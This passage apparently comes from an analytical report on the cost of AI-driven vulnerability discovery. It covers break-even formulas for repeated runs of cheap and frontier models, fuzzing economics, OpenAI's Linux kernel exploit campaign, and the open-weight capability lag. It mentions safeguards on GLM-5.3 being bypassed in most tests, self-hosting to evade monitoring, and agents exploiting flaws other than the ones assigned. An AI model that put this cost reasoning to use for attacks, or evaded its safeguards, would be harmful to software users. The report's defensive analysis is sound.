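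GLM-5.3 makes that view harder to maintain. *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (Axios, 2026) reports that when Z.ai announced the model in August, it said the model was good enough at finding and exploiting flaws to justify holding back the weights for two weeks of extra safety work. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic said in September that GLM-5.3 had produced working attacks in 12% of attempts in its tests, compared with 14% for Mythos. With rates that close, two runs of GLM-5.3 could match one run of Mythos if the second run succeeded on some bugs that the first missed.

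The 12% and 14% are averages, and two models with similar averages can succeed on different bugs. Mythos might do better on the most valuable targets and GLM-5.3 on easier ones. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in how people compare its models with GLM-5.3, although its own result makes its restricted model look less exceptional.

Open-weight models also did best in another recent test, on web applications. A Security, an Israeli company that sells an AI system for exploiting flaws, planted 14 vulnerabilities in each of its test applications and ran every model three times on the same 100 leads. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the vulnerabilities in every run, the best result of the seven models. GLM-5.3 found 86% per run but was the only model to find all of them when its three runs were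 combined. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best closed model, also found 86% per run, and 93% when its runs were combined.

Repetition therefore helped GLM-5.3 catch every flaw. DeepSeek did better in a single run but never caught them all. The applications were new, so no model could have memorised the answers. However, the test gave the models the leads, and it did not include Mythos or GPT-6 Astra. It shows that open-weight models can match several commercial models at exploiting common web flaws, which is much easier than writing an exploit for V8.

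Combining open-weight models may also help on such tasks, though the evidence here is one researcher's private test. In *DeepSeek v4 thinks different, which increases open-weight hacking capabilities*, Lebovic (2026) tested two of these models on ten scenarios in which a model had to find and exploit a vulnerability by itself. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than GLM-5.1 overall, but it approached the scenarios differently, so the two together covered more than GLM-5.1 alone.

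## What each confirmed bug costs

The cost of a confirmed bug includes the run that found it, the runs that missed it, and the work of checking everything the runs reported. A cheap model saves money only if its lower price more than covers the cost of the extra runs and checks.

### The break-even formula

Suppose a run costs c dollars and finds a particular bug with probability p. The number of runs needed for a chance q of finding it is:

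n = ln(1 − q) / ln(1 − p)

Multiplying n by c gives the total cost. The target q changes every model's cost by the same factor, so a comparison of two models needs only the value of this expression for each:

c / −ln(1 − p)

The model with the lower value is cheaper. The denominator, −ln(1 − p), is almost equal to p when p is small, but it is 0.69 when p is 50% and 2.30 when p is 90%.

Hacktron's *Why Mythos doesn't matter (for us)* gives an example in which a large model succeeds 90% of the time at $10 a run and a small one 50% of the time at $1. Dividing the cost of a run by −ln(1 − success rate) gives 10/2.30, or 4.3, for the large model and 1/0.69, or 1.4, for the small one. The small model therefore costs about a third as much for the same chance of success.

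Ten runs of the small model cost as much as one run of the large one. For a 90% chance of finding a bug, the small model therefore breaks even when p, its chance of finding the bug in a single run, is about 0.21, because ten runs then all miss it 10% of the time. Below that rate, the large model is cheaper.

More generally, if one run of the strong model succeeds with probability P and costs r times as much as a run of the cheap model, the cheap model breaks even when each of its runs succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − P)^(1/r). The table lists this break-even rate for several values of r.

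| Strong model's success rate | Cheap model at a fifth of the price | At a tenth | At a fiftieth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 37% | 21% | 4.5% |
| 50% | 13% | 6.7% | 1.4% |
| 10% | 2.1% | 1.0% | 0.21% |
| 1% | 0.20% | 0.10% | 0.02% |

For hard bugs, a cheap model breaks even when its success rate per run is roughly the strong model's rate divided by the ratio of their prices. The break-even rate is higher when the strong model almost always succeeds, because the cheap model's successes are spread unevenly across sets of runs. Ten runs with a 9% success rate produce 0.9 successes on average, but 39% of such sets contain none.

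The number of runs must be whole, which sometimes helps the cheap model. To reach a 95% chance of success, the large model in the example needs two runs, which cost $20 and give it a 99% chance. The small model can reach 95% for the same $20 even if each run succeeds only 14% of the time.

The formula also assumes that the user buys a fixed number of runs. A user who knows a bug exists and has a crash check can stop at the first success. The average cost is then c/p, and the small model breaks even at 9%. In unfamiliar code, a series of failures may mean there is no bug, so the user has to decide in advance how much to spend.

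A cheap model can save money on some bugs and waste it on others, because p, the chance that one run finds the bug, varies between bugs. Hacktron limits its claim accordingly, arguing that 99% of applications are simpler than a browser's compiler.

### Adding the cost of checking

Microsoft's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve* divides the cost of fuzzing into a one-time setup cost, a cost for each test and a cost for handling each bug. The same division works for model runs, except that the user also has to handle false findings. If a run returns m candidates and each costs v dollars to check, the full cost of the run is c + mv, which replaces c in the formula.

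The next table applies this to the same two models. One run of the large model reaches the 90% target, while the small one needs four. The large model returns five candidates per run, and the last two columns show the small model's cost if it returns five or 20.

| Cost of each check | Large model, 1 run | Small model, 4 runs, 5 candidates each | Small model, 4 runs, 20 candidates each |
|---|---|---|---|
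| $0.01 | $10.05 | $4.20 | $4.80 |
| $0.10 | $10.50 | $6.00 | $12.00 |
| $1 | $15 | $24 | $84 |
| $10 | $60 | $204 | $804 |

The small model loses its cost advantage once a check costs more than $0.40 with five candidates per run, or more than $0.08 with 20. An automatic crash check can cost less than $0.08. A manual check costs $10 if the person earns $60 an hour and spends ten minutes on each candidate, and the price of the model then hardly matters.

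The table counts every candidate as new. If several runs report the same suspicious line, the user has to check it only once, so the small model stays competitive at a somewhat higher price per check than these figures suggest.

By Hacktron's measurements, reaching a 90% chance of finding flaw B cost $40 less with GPT-5.4 nano than with GPT-5.4, but nano's seven scans would return about 546 findings and GPT-5.4's five about 150. If none were duplicates, checking the extra findings would cancel the saving once each check cost more than about $0.10. Authentication flaws don't cause crashes, so another model would have to do the checking at that price.

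When the model is almost free, people's time can make up most of the cost. In clearbluejar's test, Gemma 4 31B ran on a single consumer graphics card and left 30 findings to review, one of them real. At ten minutes each, reading them would take five hours and cost $300 at the same wage of $60 an hour. An hour of this work also costs more than either of the cost differences between the two strategies in *Silent Failures*, which were $41 and $1.

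Skilled guidance also costs money. Hacktron's researcher spent one to two days finding the two flaws, which at $60 an hour would add roughly $480 to $960 to the $200 in tokens.

### What fuzzing taught about cost

Long before language models could find bugs, users of fuzzers faced the question of how much extra computing would help. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, analysed more than four years of processor time in which two popular fuzzers tested almost 300 open-source programs. They found that twice as many machines find the same bugs in half the time, but that finding each additional bug within a fixed time requires exponentially more machines.

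On one set of programs, a single machine took almost six hours to produce crashes in 166 fuzzing campaigns. With 512 machines, the same crashes would take less than a minute. The total machine time stays about the same, so getting the crashes faster costs no more, though it requires more machines at once.

Finding new bugs took many more machines, because each doubling of the number of machines added only roughly the same number of bugs. Böhme and Falk illustrate this with a company that runs its fuzzers on 2.5 million machines for a month, finds five new critical bugs and fixes them. An attacker with twice as many machines and the same fuzzers would have a chance of about 15% or less of finding another bug in a month. With 100 times as many machines, the attacker would find at most five more.

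Böhme and Falk used recorded campaigns to estimate the effect of adding machines, instead of running their experiments on thousands of them. They assumed that twice the machines would produce the same inputs in half the time. This leaves out the overhead of coordinating the machines, so the real cost of each new bug would be higher.

Their explanation uses the expected number of bugs found after n inputs:

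S(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ]

Here pᵢ is the chance that one input triggers bug i, and the sum covers all the bugs. If n is the number of model runs rather than inputs, each term is the pass@k formula for one bug, and the total is the expected number of bugs that n runs find.

Suppose a program has four bugs, and a single run has a 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% chance of finding them, respectively. Thirty runs find an average of 1.3 bugs, 300 runs find 2.2 and 3,000 runs find 3.2. Each additional bug takes about ten times as many runs as the previous one, because a single run is a tenth as likely to find it.

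The same arithmetic applies to independent model runs, so the cost of finding additional bugs should also rise steeply for models when success rates vary this widely. A model user would notice the rise sooner, because a model run usually costs cents or dollars, while a fuzzer can make more than 1,000 attempts a second.

A better model can raise the success rate per run. In the four-bug example, a model with ten times the success rate on each of the three hardest bugs would need a tenth as many runs to find them, so for those bugs it would be worth up to ten times the price per run.

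### More processors or more reasoning

Team Atlanta's *More CPUs Won't Find More Bugs* compares these two ways of spending money. The team tested part of the system with which it won an AI security competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. The test set contained 54 vulnerabilities in 22 Java projects: 19 real CVEs, 20 from the competition and 15 that the team had planted.

The team first ran Jazzer, a fuzzer for Java, with three processor cores for 12 hours per target. It then used 50 cores for 24 hours, or about 33 times as much processor time. Jazzer triggered eight of the 54 vulnerabilities each time. Half the targets reached 95% of their final code coverage within 15 minutes.

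Doubling the computing five times therefore added nothing, which is worse than Böhme and Falk's rule suggests. Many of the remaining flaws needed structured inputs, such as a valid archive with a particular file inside, and random changes almost never produce one. Jazzer never reached the dangerous code for 46% of the vulnerabilities, and reached it without triggering the flaw for another 39%.

Team Atlanta's own system, Gondar, adds model agents that read the code and build inputs for Jazzer to vary. Jazzer's sanitizers, which detect crashes and misuse of dangerous operations, confirm the results. The table compares the costs.

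| Configuration | Vulnerabilities triggered, of 54 | Total cost | Cost per vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jazzer alone, 50 cores | 8 | $3,264 | $408 |
| Gondar with GPT-5-nano | 27 | $182 | $6.74 |
| Gondar with GLM-5, an open-weight model | 35 | $392 | $11.21 |
| Gondar with three flagship models, tested separately | 37 to 41 | about $2,400 to $3,100 | $66 to $74 |

GLM-5 had a far lower average cost per bug than the flagship models. The best flagship result included six more vulnerabilities than GLM-5's, but the extra spending came to roughly $330 to $450 for each of those six, so the average understates what the last few bugs cost.

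The same extra money would have paid for five or six more complete searches with GLM-5. Team Atlanta's post gives one result for each configuration, so it does not show whether those searches would have found the missing six. They might have, because a model can try a different idea in each run, but if GLM-5 could not work out the necessary inputs, they might have failed as the extra processors did. The hosting company FriendliAI supported the GLM-5 experiment, and Team Atlanta designed both Gondar and the benchmark.

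AISLE's *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* argues that each stronger model exposes bugs that earlier models could not find, much as OpenSSL still had flaws after years of fuzzing. AISLE sells vulnerability discovery, so it has an interest in concluding that discovery will stay valuable. Team Atlanta's results support the narrower point that a different method can find bugs when more of the old method finds none.

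### The bill for a thousand runs

Searches of whole operating systems give a better idea of the cost of finding unknown bugs. Carlini and colleagues ran Claude Mythos Preview on OpenBSD a thousand times for under $20,000, an average of under $20 per run.

If only one of the 1,000 runs found the most serious flaw, the best estimate of the average cost of finding it is about $20,000, even though the successful run itself cost less than $50. That estimate is very uncertain because it is based on a single success. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 0.003% to 0.56%, so at $20 a run, the average cost could be as low as $3,600 or as high as about $800,000.

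The cost of the thousand runs also covered several dozen other findings. If there were 40, the average cost would be about $500 per finding, though most were less serious and some may have needed further checking.

A model at a fiftieth of the price would break even on the serious flaw if it succeeded about once in 50,000 runs. Even a test of 1,000 runs could not distinguish that rate from zero, so the OpenBSD result alone does not show whether a cheap model would have cost less.

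### When the stronger model is cheaper

OpenAI's searches of the Linux kernel are the clearest case of a stronger model lowering the cost per bug. OpenAI was looking for local privilege escalation flaws, which let an ordinary user gain root access, or full control of the computer. In July 2026, a run with GPT-5.6 Sol found 166 such flaws for $513,690, or about $3,094 each, iTnews reports. In October, a stronger unreleased model found 948 for $1,213,430, or about $1,279 each. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published on 4 November, says the October run also generated patches for all 948.

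In the October run, agents first selected the parts of the kernel that ordinary users can reach. ENTER.CO's Spanish-language report *OpenAI* puts these at 5,034 targets with about 2.8 million lines of code, roughly 7% of the kernel. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026), other agents searched this code in 12 hours, then spent 30 hours trying to trigger the suspected bugs in isolated virtual machines. Agents then wrote exploits for the most promising bugs and tested them with the standard protections switched on.

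The last column of the table divides the cost of the whole run by the count at each stage. This overstates the cost per item at the earlier stages, but it shows how much the cost per bug depends on what counts as a bug.

| Stage | Count | Whole cost divided by count |
|---|---|---|
| Possible bugs | 2,308 | $526 |
| Bugs reproduced in a virtual machine | 1,724 | $704 |
| Working root exploits | 1,169 | $1,038 |
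| Distinct flaws, one for each patch | 948 | $1,279 |

Finding 948 flaws with GPT-5.6 Sol would have cost at least $2.9 million at its July cost per flaw, and probably more, since each additional flaw tends to be harder to find. The October model also searched a kernel that had received three more months of security fixes. It still found enough additional flaws to lower the average cost per flaw by 59%, whatever each attempt cost.

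The agents could trigger about 75% of the model's suspected bugs, so they examined an average of 1.3 candidates for each bug they reproduced. TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* reports that incorrect analysis by the model explained only 3% of the findings that did not reproduce. A model that produced 30 candidates for each real bug would have required more than 20 times as many reproduction attempts per bug.

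In an early run, OpenAI's agents claimed 200 root exploits, but human reviewers found that 20 used an unknown flaw other than the one the agent had been assigned. OpenAI then added an independent check that each exploit uses the intended bug.

Security researchers also review every exploit and patch before OpenAI reports it, and the $1,279 doesn't include their time. If reviewing each flaw took eight hours at $60 an hour, it would add $480, or 38%. The comparison with July would still hold unless the October findings took much longer to review than the July ones.

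Other people had already found some of the flaws. By the end of the ten-day project, maintainers had patched 61 of them and prepared patches for 43, and another 299 were under public discussion. Excluding these 403 raises the cost to about $2,230 per remaining flaw. Comparing that figure with July's would require excluding already-known flaws from July's 166 too, but there is no published count of those.

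OpenAI also ran the system on an adapted version of Google's kernelCTF, a hardened Linux kernel that exposes less code to attack. That test produced 21 root exploits for $32,936, or about $1,570 each. The price per exploit was similar on this harder target, although the test was much smaller.

These figures are far below the $20,000 and $70,000 that two hacking competitions have paid for a Linux root exploit. OpenAI multiplied those prizes by 948 to get a hypothetical value of $18.9 million to $66.3 million. No competition would buy 948 exploits at those prices, so the prizes are a more useful comparison for a single flaw than for the total.

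The evidence comes from OpenAI, which has not named the October model or the version of Linux it attacked. iTnews notes that outsiders cannot yet verify parts of the work. OpenAI also sets the API prices used to calculate the costs, and customers could not buy access to the October model at the time. Changes to the pipeline between July and October may explain some of the improvement.

Both runs used expensive closed models. The results show that paying for a stronger model can lower the cost per bug, but not whether an open-weight model would have cost even less. An open-weight model might find the easiest of the 948 flaws for less money but be unable to find the hardest at any price.

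### A price gap of 46 to one

*CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, November 2026) directly compares an open-weight model with a leading closed one on price. The benchmark's 250 tasks cover eight programming languages and use vulnerabilities planted in real open-source projects. The models were told what the software did and what an attacker might want, but not what kind of flaw to look for, where it was or how many places it affected.

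A pass means that the model found and repaired the flaw. Software checks that the repaired program blocks a set of attacks and still passes its ordinary tests. Repairing a flaw is harder than describing one, and many of the tasks involve flaws that would never cause a crash, so the cost per pass doesn't measure the cost of a crash-confirmed bug.

Every model had four attempts at each task, of up to one hour each. The table shows three of the 11 models tested. The last column is calculated from the cost of one attempt.

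| Model | Passed in one attempt | Passed at least once in four | Cost of one attempt | Cost of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.1% | 79.2% | $1.85 | $7.40 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (open-weight) | 57.6% | 73.6% | $0.04 | $0.16 |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | 42.0% | 63.6% | $0.58 | $2.32 |

Four attempts with DeepSeek solved more tasks than one attempt with Opus, for less than a tenth of the price. Four attempts with GLM-5.3 cost more than one Opus attempt and solved fewer tasks, so an open-weight model is not always cheaper.

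Opus also gained from repeated attempts. DeepSeek failed all four attempts on 66 tasks, and Opus failed all four on 52. For the price of one Opus attempt, a user could make 46 attempts with DeepSeek, but four attempts are too few to tell how many of the 66 tasks it would eventually solve. If all the tasks had been equally hard for DeepSeek, it would have solved about 97% of them in four attempts, so some of the 66 may need far more.

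Someone using DeepSeek to repair real software would also have to tell which of the four repairs worked. The benchmark had attacks designed for each planted flaw, but a developer looking for an unknown flaw has no such tests.

The models used different harnesses, and a refusal by a model's safety filter counted as a failure. The comparison therefore measures the service a customer would receive and may understate what a closed model could do without its filters.

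### The cost of hosting an open-weight model

The $0.04 in *CWE-bench* is an API cost, based on what a company charges to run the model for its customers. Someone who runs the model on their own machine has to pay for the hardware, electricity and maintenance, including while the machine is idle. The cost of each run is:

hourly cost of the machine / (runs completed per busy hour × share of time in use)

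The figures in this example are assumptions. A $200,000 server that lasts three years costs about $7.60 an hour, before electricity, repairs and staff. Suppose these bring the total to $20 an hour. If the server is always busy and completes 20 runs an hour, each run costs $1, but if it is busy only a quarter of the time, each run costs $4.

That difference can reverse the result of Hacktron's example. If a run costs $4 with the small model and $10 with the large one, the small model's break-even success rate rises from 21% to 60%. Its assumed success rate of 50% is then too low, because the four runs required cost $16.

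Repeated sampling makes it easier to keep a machine busy, because many independent runs can share it. Renting also avoids paying for most idle time if the user can return the machine when the search ends. Buying suits someone who expects to search continuously.

The $20-an-hour server would have to complete 500 attempts an hour to match DeepSeek's price of $0.04 per attempt. Four DeepSeek attempts would still cost less than one Opus attempt if each cost under about $0.46, which would require 44 attempts an hour. Whether one server could manage this depends on the model's size and the number of tokens each attempt uses.

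A self-hosted model that needs more tokens per run, as GLM-5.1 did in Provos's tests, also occupies the machine for longer.

An attacker might host a model even when an outside service is cheaper, to avoid being monitored or banned. The higher cost of self-hosting may therefore be the relevant one for an attacker.

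## How much repeated attempts shorten the open-weight lag

How far open-weight models lag behind frontier models depends on how many attempts each model gets. The same open-weight model may trail by six months under one limit on attempts and not at all under another.

### Three budgets

yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, gives a simple formula for the lag. If an open-weight model comes out on date D with a score of S, and T is the earliest date on which a closed model had scored at least S, the lag is D − T. On a general index of model capability, GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June 2026, matching GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model had reached 60 by then, and nobody can measure the lag at that level until an open-weight model gets there.

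Effective lag adds a budget to this formula. If both models get the same number of runs at each bug, the lag compares the models themselves. If both get the same amount of money, the cheaper model gets more runs, which is a suitable comparison for a buyer who could use either. A third version gives the open-weight model many runs and the frontier model only one. This usually produces the shortest lag, but it shows only when someone without the frontier model can find as much as that model found in a single run.

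### An invented example

Suppose frontier models released in January, April, July and October find 10%, 20%, 35% and 55% of the bugs in a test set in a single run. An open-weight model released in October finds 20%. Frontier models reached 20% in April, so the open-weight model trails by six months.

In ten runs, the open model finds 89% of the bugs if all of them are equally hard. That is more than the October frontier model finds in one run, so the lag disappears. If half the bugs are beyond the open model's ability, it finds each of the others in 40% of runs, and about 50% of the whole set in ten runs. Assuming the frontier score rose steadily from 35% in July to 55% in October, it passed that level less than a month before the open model came out.

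The table adds a comparison at equal money, in which a frontier run costs five times as much as an open-weight run.

| Runs at each bug | All bugs equally hard: open model finds | Lag | Half the bugs out of reach: open model finds | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One each | 20% | 6 months | 20% | 6 months |
| Five open, one frontier | 67% | none | 46% | 1.3 months |
| Ten open, one frontier | 89% | none | 50% | 0.8 months |
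| Ten each | 89% | 6 months | 50% | 6 months |

In the last row, frontier users repeat their runs too. If all the bugs are equally hard, ten runs of the April frontier model also find 89% of them, so the lag returns to six months. But the October frontier model's lead over the open model shrinks from 35 percentage points to 11, because ten runs of it find nearly all the bugs.

If the open model cannot find half the bugs however many times it runs, the October frontier model still finds at least 55% with ten runs, because extra runs cannot lower its score. The six-month figure for this case depends on the assumption that the April frontier model could not find those bugs either.

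Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues' results on CWE-bench follow the same pattern. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash beat Claude Opus 5.5 when it had four attempts and Opus had one, but not when both had four.

### What the published estimates allow

The table lists the main estimates from 2026.

| Source | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July | 70 narrow cyber tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI, July | Attacks on simulated networks | just under 7 months for the best open-weight model |
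| Lyptus Research | 291 cyber tasks | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI, May | General capability | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October | Cyber benchmarks, mostly exploit writing | 6 to 7 months |

None of these estimates includes the extra attempts that open-weight models' lower price would buy. AISI made five attempts at each narrow task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, but reported the average success rate. A model that solved a task once in five attempts scored 20% on it, but would have scored 100% under pass@5. On the simulated networks, AISI likewise averaged the results of ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each.

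AISI also tested whether a larger budget per run would change the lag. It raised the limit on the narrow tasks to 50 million tokens for both open-weight and closed models and used its full set of 96 tasks. Each open-weight model still matched the same closed models as before, so the lag did not change. AISI did not test giving more runs to only one of the two groups.

At equal spending, how much repeated attempts would shorten the lag depends on which open-weight model the buyer chooses. At list prices, a full-length run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The price of one Opus run would therefore buy fewer than two GLM-5.2 runs but about 71 DeepSeek runs. DeepSeek also had the larger gap to close. It was weaker than GLM-5.2 and got less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was already seven months old and had never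 led the field.

The research organisation Epoch AI compares models by combining many benchmark scores into one index. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found that open models have trailed the best closed models by an average of eight points since January, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, applied a similar method to cybersecurity and found GLM-5.3 to be the leading open-weight model. The cyber index draws on about fifteen benchmarks that, according to Epoch AI, mostly test exploit writing, so the 6–7 month lag may not apply to finding bugs.

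The Lyptus study gives some idea of how much a larger token budget helps. It measured each model's time horizon, the length of task it can handle, based on how long the task takes a human. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 hours with two million tokens to 10.5 hours with ten million. The horizon of frontier models has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so this 3.4-fold increase equals about ten months of progress at that rate.

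If an open-weight model gained as much from five times the tokens, it would more than close its 5.7-month lag, as long as the frontier model stayed at two million tokens. But the gain was measured on a frontier model, whose users can also raise their budgets. Giving a model more tokens also differs from giving it fresh attempts.

### Different lags for different tasks

The lag varies considerably by task, and for GLM-5.3 on CyberGym it was roughly four months. In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% in August, slightly above Claude Mythos 5 at 83.8%, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Anthropic had already reported 83% for Mythos Preview in April.

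GLM-5.3 was further behind at writing exploits. It scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 78.0% for Mythos 5. On ExploitGym, it completed 130 tasks within six hours each, compared with 247 for Mythos 5. It would need at least two runs to match one Mythos 5 run on ExploitGym, even if the two runs solved entirely different tasks.

An estimate of the lag can also go out of date quickly. According to Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, the model uses the same base as GLM-5.2, released two months earlier, and all its gains come from post-training, the later stage in which developers refine a model's skills. Z.ai reports that the model's scores on exploitation benchmarks more than doubled and that its cyber capability grew faster than the company expected.

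### Hacktron's test on 15 patched bugs

*Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, by Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini, compared eight models in Hacktron's own harness on Fider, an open-source web application for collecting user feedback. The models had to search old code for 15 bugs that Fider's maintainers had fixed after the AI security companies XBOW and Aikido reported them. They could read the code and write test scripts but had no internet access. All the fixes were released after the models' stated training cutoffs, so the models should not have seen them in training.

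| Model | Open-weight? | Bugs found, of 15 | Critical or high severity, of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | No | 11 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | 11 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | No | 9 | 6 |
| DeepSeek V4 | Yes | 8 | 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | Yes | 7 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | No | 6 | 4 |
| Kimi K2.7 | Yes | 6 | 4 |
| MiniMax M3 | Yes | 3 | 2 |

Two open-weight models beat Opus 4.8 but were still behind the frontier. Sonnet 4.6, released in February, found 11 bugs, while GLM-5.2, released in June, found seven, so GLM-5.2 trailed by at least three and a half months on this test. Pedhapati and colleagues could not explain Opus's low score, but suspected that safety restrictions or a tendency to dismiss real bugs it had found had held it back.

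Hacktron published one score per model, so the effect of repeated runs is unknown. If every bug were equally hard for DeepSeek, two runs would find 11.7 of the 15 on average, slightly more than one run of GPT-5.5. If DeepSeek found the same eight bugs each time, it would not match GPT-5.5 however many times it ran.

The hardest case is a critical flaw that let an attacker take over an account without logging in. Only GPT-5.5 and Gemini found it, while all four open-weight models missed it. If those four had the same success rate, their four failures would rule out only rates above about 53%, so they might find the flaw in a few more runs.

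The choice of harness affected the results at least as much as the choice between the best open and closed models. GPT-5.5 found only seven bugs when run in OpenAI's Codex, one fewer than DeepSeek found when run in Hacktron's harness. Hacktron sells that harness, and the scores do not account for false reports. Most of the bugs involved problems such as faulty access rights and unsafe web content, which no sanitizer would detect.

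### Attackers need one bug and defenders need many

An attacker can often succeed with one usable flaw, while a defender has to find and fix as many as possible. How much this favours the attacker depends on whether both sides tend to find the same bugs.

A hypothetical program has 50 bugs, and a cheap model finds each one in 25% of runs. A defender runs the model ten times and fixes every bug it finds, and then an attacker runs the same model ten times. The defender misses about three bugs, and the attacker has a 93% chance of finding at least one of them.

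Now suppose the model finds each of 25 bugs in half its runs and each of the other 25 in only one run in a thousand. The average is still about 25%, but the defender almost certainly removes all the easy bugs, and the attacker's chance of finding anything falls to 24%. Repeated runs help a defender who searches first more when bugs vary widely in difficulty, even though that variation makes it harder to catch up with a stronger model by repetition.

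The example assumes that the defender fixes every bug before the attacker starts. Developers of open-weight models can give defenders some of the time they need by searching important software for bugs before releasing the weights. Alongside GLM-5.3, Z.ai published a list of 2,436 vulnerabilities it said it had found in 269 open-source projects, according to eWeek. Axios reports that Z.ai also offered to scan maintainers' code. But Z.ai planned to wait only two weeks before releasing the weights, and most repairs take far longer.

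Open-weight models can also help defenders when closed models' restrictions block their work. Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's models because the safety restrictions on US frontier models prevented it from using them for the investigation.

According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, of SaferAI, thinks this overstates the benefit because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Delangue's argument fits software with a central developer who can update every copy quickly, but Papadatos's is stronger for organisations that run old systems and install updates slowly.

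### When a patch reveals the bug

A security fix shows an attacker where the bug was. In open-source software, the changed code is often public before most users have installed the update, so an attacker can study it and target those who haven't. The attacker can also check whether an exploit works by running it against the unpatched program. Many cheap attempts help most when the bug's location is known and each attempt can be tested this way.

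In Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview built eight working exploits from 18 recent Firefox patches without human help. Working from 21 Windows kernel patches without the source code, it built eight exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. Anthropic found that its public models could also build such exploits with their safeguards off, but fewer.

The open-weight model GLM-5.3 has also turned Firefox fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working exploits, according to an October 2026 report summarised on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page. It succeeded for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Lambert points out that an attacker would still have to get people to visit a malicious website.

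Early access for defenders can add to this problem because it produces many fixes at once. Mozilla fixed 423 Firefox security bugs in April 2026 after gaining access to Mythos Preview, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (Mozilla, 2026) credits both stronger models and Mozilla's improved methods for directing them and filtering their output. Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix to protect users who update late. This protects them less if a model can work out the flaw from the changed code.

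The UK's National Cyber Security Centre now advises organisations to deal with vulnerabilities "within hours, not days", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

### How long early access protects

Early access protects users from a bug only if defenders find it, fix it and install the fix before attackers can find the bug. Suppose an open-weight model trails by six months when given the same number of attempts, and attackers' repeated runs cut this lag to four months. If a fix takes three months to reach users, early access protects them only from bugs that defenders find in the first month. If it takes a week, that protected period grows to about 3.8 months. With the full six-month lag and three-month fixes, the period would be only three months, so in this invented case faster patching more than makes up for the attackers'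 extra attempts.

Anthropic considers the defenders' head start from Mythos Preview over. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, September 2026) says that Project Glasswing let defenders find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities before attackers had comparable models, but that such models "have now arrived". Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, with the weights to follow two weeks later. By Anthropic's account, the head start lasted a little under five months. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of Anthropic's simulated tests.

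Lee and Barry's estimate is hard to reconcile with this. It implies that GLM-5.3, when announced, matched the frontier of six to seven months earlier, in January or February, before Mythos Preview was public. The two assessments may differ because an index averages many tests, while Anthropic asked whether the model could build complete exploits by itself. An attacker who can retry needs only an occasional success, so a model may become dangerous before its average score matches that of Mythos.

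AISLE's position implies an even shorter head start for finding bugs. Fort argued in April that cheap models had already made vulnerability discovery widely available. He worried that treating a restricted model as essential would discourage organisations from using the tools they already had. However, his tests gave models the faulty code. He also accepted that Mythos was better than other models at the creative engineering that difficult exploits require, so restricting it could still delay attacks that depend on them.

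Independent evaluators' assessments fall between those of the two companies. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks at its release, but significantly weaker than the best closed US models. AISI estimated a lag of 4 to 7 months, which it described as a short window for defenders to prepare. Neither evaluator adjusted for attackers' extra attempts. These don't help with bugs that a cheap model can never find, but for bugs it can sometimes find, the window is probably shorter than the evaluators estimated.

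Frontier models have also improved since then. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a simulated company network with stronger defences than its earlier tests and no deliberately planted way in. With their safeguards off, both Astra models took control of the network in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, so repeated attempts did not make up for using a weaker model in this test. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that the network had no human defenders and that a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

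The typical cost of solving the network fell from $429 with GPT-6 Astra to $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. A comparison at equal spending therefore has to use current frontier prices as well as cheap open-weight ones. If a new frontier model costs less than half as much per success as the previous one, an open-weight model's price advantage can shrink even if its own price doesn't change.
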